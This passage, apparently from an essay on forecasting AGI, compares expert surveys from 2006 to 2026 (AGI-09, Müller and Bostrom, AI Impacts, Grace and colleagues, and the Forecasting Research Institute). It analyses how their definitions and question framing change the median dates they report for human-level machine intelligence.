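With 21 respondents, small differences mean very little. The respondent who blogged about the survey found it odd that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, but only 38% expected one to match a third-grader by then. Those percentages presumably represent nine people and eight people.

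The respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and the response rate is unknown. People who attend an AGI conference are also likely to be unusually optimistic about AGI. This optimism probably made their dates too early, but it less obviously explains why they disagreed about the order. If anything, people with a shared goal should agree more than AI researchers in general.

Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled the AGI conference again in 2011. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that sixty of the more than 200 people registered replied, and that nearly half of those sixty expected AGI before 2030. The question asked about AGI "(however I define it)", so respondents used their own definitions. This avoided an argument about definitions, but the result may combine forecasts of up to sixty different things.

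A 2006 poll had very different results. At a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people said when they expected machines to be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of these, 41% answered more than fifty years and another 41% answered never. The wording, which echoes the Dartmouth proposal, sets a more demanding standard than a third-grade exam, and most respondents came from outside the AGI community. It is unclear from the two polls whether the wording or the audience made the difference.

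### "Most human professions"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "human-level intelligence", which they considered "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance", and "artificial general intelligence", which would have associated the survey with one camp.

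| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI researchers' median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was the earliest of any group, but only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The overall median was also 2040, partly because AGI researchers gave 72 of the 170 replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the survey for this, and points out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI.

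The new definition also had problems. One expert wrote that they could not say what a "typical human" was. The phrase is odd because a typical human can't do most professions. Under a literal reading, a machine would qualify as a surgeon if it could perform surgery only as well as the average person. Most respondents probably thought of a typical surgeon instead, but the survey doesn't show how many did.

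Müller and Bostrom admitted afterwards that they should perhaps have explained "most" too. It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. As with Nilsson's employment test, a machine that could do fifty very common jobs might meet the second standard but not the first.

### Every task, or every job

In 2016, AI Impacts and academic colleagues ran a survey with a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, partly because they feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The new definition required that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents answered questions about particular occupations and then estimated when machines would be able to do all occupations, which the survey called full automation of labour.

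The results make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, when machines beat people at every task. But according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 40 years and of full automation in 90. Respondents even put the automation of one job, AI researcher, 50 years away, ten years later than other respondents expected machines to beat people at every task. Among those who gave probabilities instead of dates, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

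A much larger survey in October 2023 found the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (first released in 2024), reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The forecast put an even chance at 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

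Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the time employers take to adopt new technology should not explain the gap. The definition of full automation also refers to an occupation as a "task". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, nonetheless describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

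The 69-year gap is not purely an effect of the definition, because the two questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficulties that "every task" did not bring to mind. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

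The way a question is asked can also change the forecast date, even when the definition stays the same. In the same survey, half the respondents gave the years in which they thought high-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. A difference between forecasts is therefore not necessarily a disagreement about what human-level means. Many respondents may not have had a firm opinion about the date.

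A real change in the definition, on the other hand, can have little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked about "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". "Almost" could exclude the hardest tasks, which might take decades longer than the rest. Yet respondents predicted an even chance by 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, which required every task. The surveys were three years apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but people seem to respond less to the literal requirements than to what the question makes them imagine.

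The 2009 survey offers a smaller but better controlled comparison, because the same people answered about every milestone on the same form. The median predicted dates for third-grade work and Nobel-quality science were 15 years apart.

### The 2026 panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

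The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance.

| Survey | What machines must do | Compared with | Median or combined date for a 50% chance |
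|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Pass the Turing test | A person in conversation | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, more cheaply | Human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, more cheaply | Human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | The top tenth of professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

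The 2026 definition is stricter than the 2023 one about how well the machine must perform, but more lenient about cost and physical work. It also requires one system to do everything, whereas the 2023 definition refers only to "machines", so a collection of specialised programs and robots would meet it. The forecast dates of 2047 and 2050 are close, but they are for different events.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. For someone who gave all these answers, the overall probability of AGI would be 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three-quarters of 80%). If the probability rose steadily in between, it would pass 50% in about 2057. The condition alone can therefore account for a difference of about seven years, though this is a rough estimate because the medians come from different people.

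The panel was forecasting when more than half of its members would agree that a system meeting the definition existed, rather than when the system would arrive. Someone who expected such a system in 2040, followed by ten years of argument over whether it had met every condition, should have answered 2050. Even a detailed definition leaves room for that argument, and a footnote to the published results summarises this definition as beating "the top human performance", a higher standard than the top tenth of professionals.

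Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The 2023 survey supports this. Everyone who answered the question about tasks had the same definition, yet their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and, according to AI Impacts, a 90% chance by 2186.
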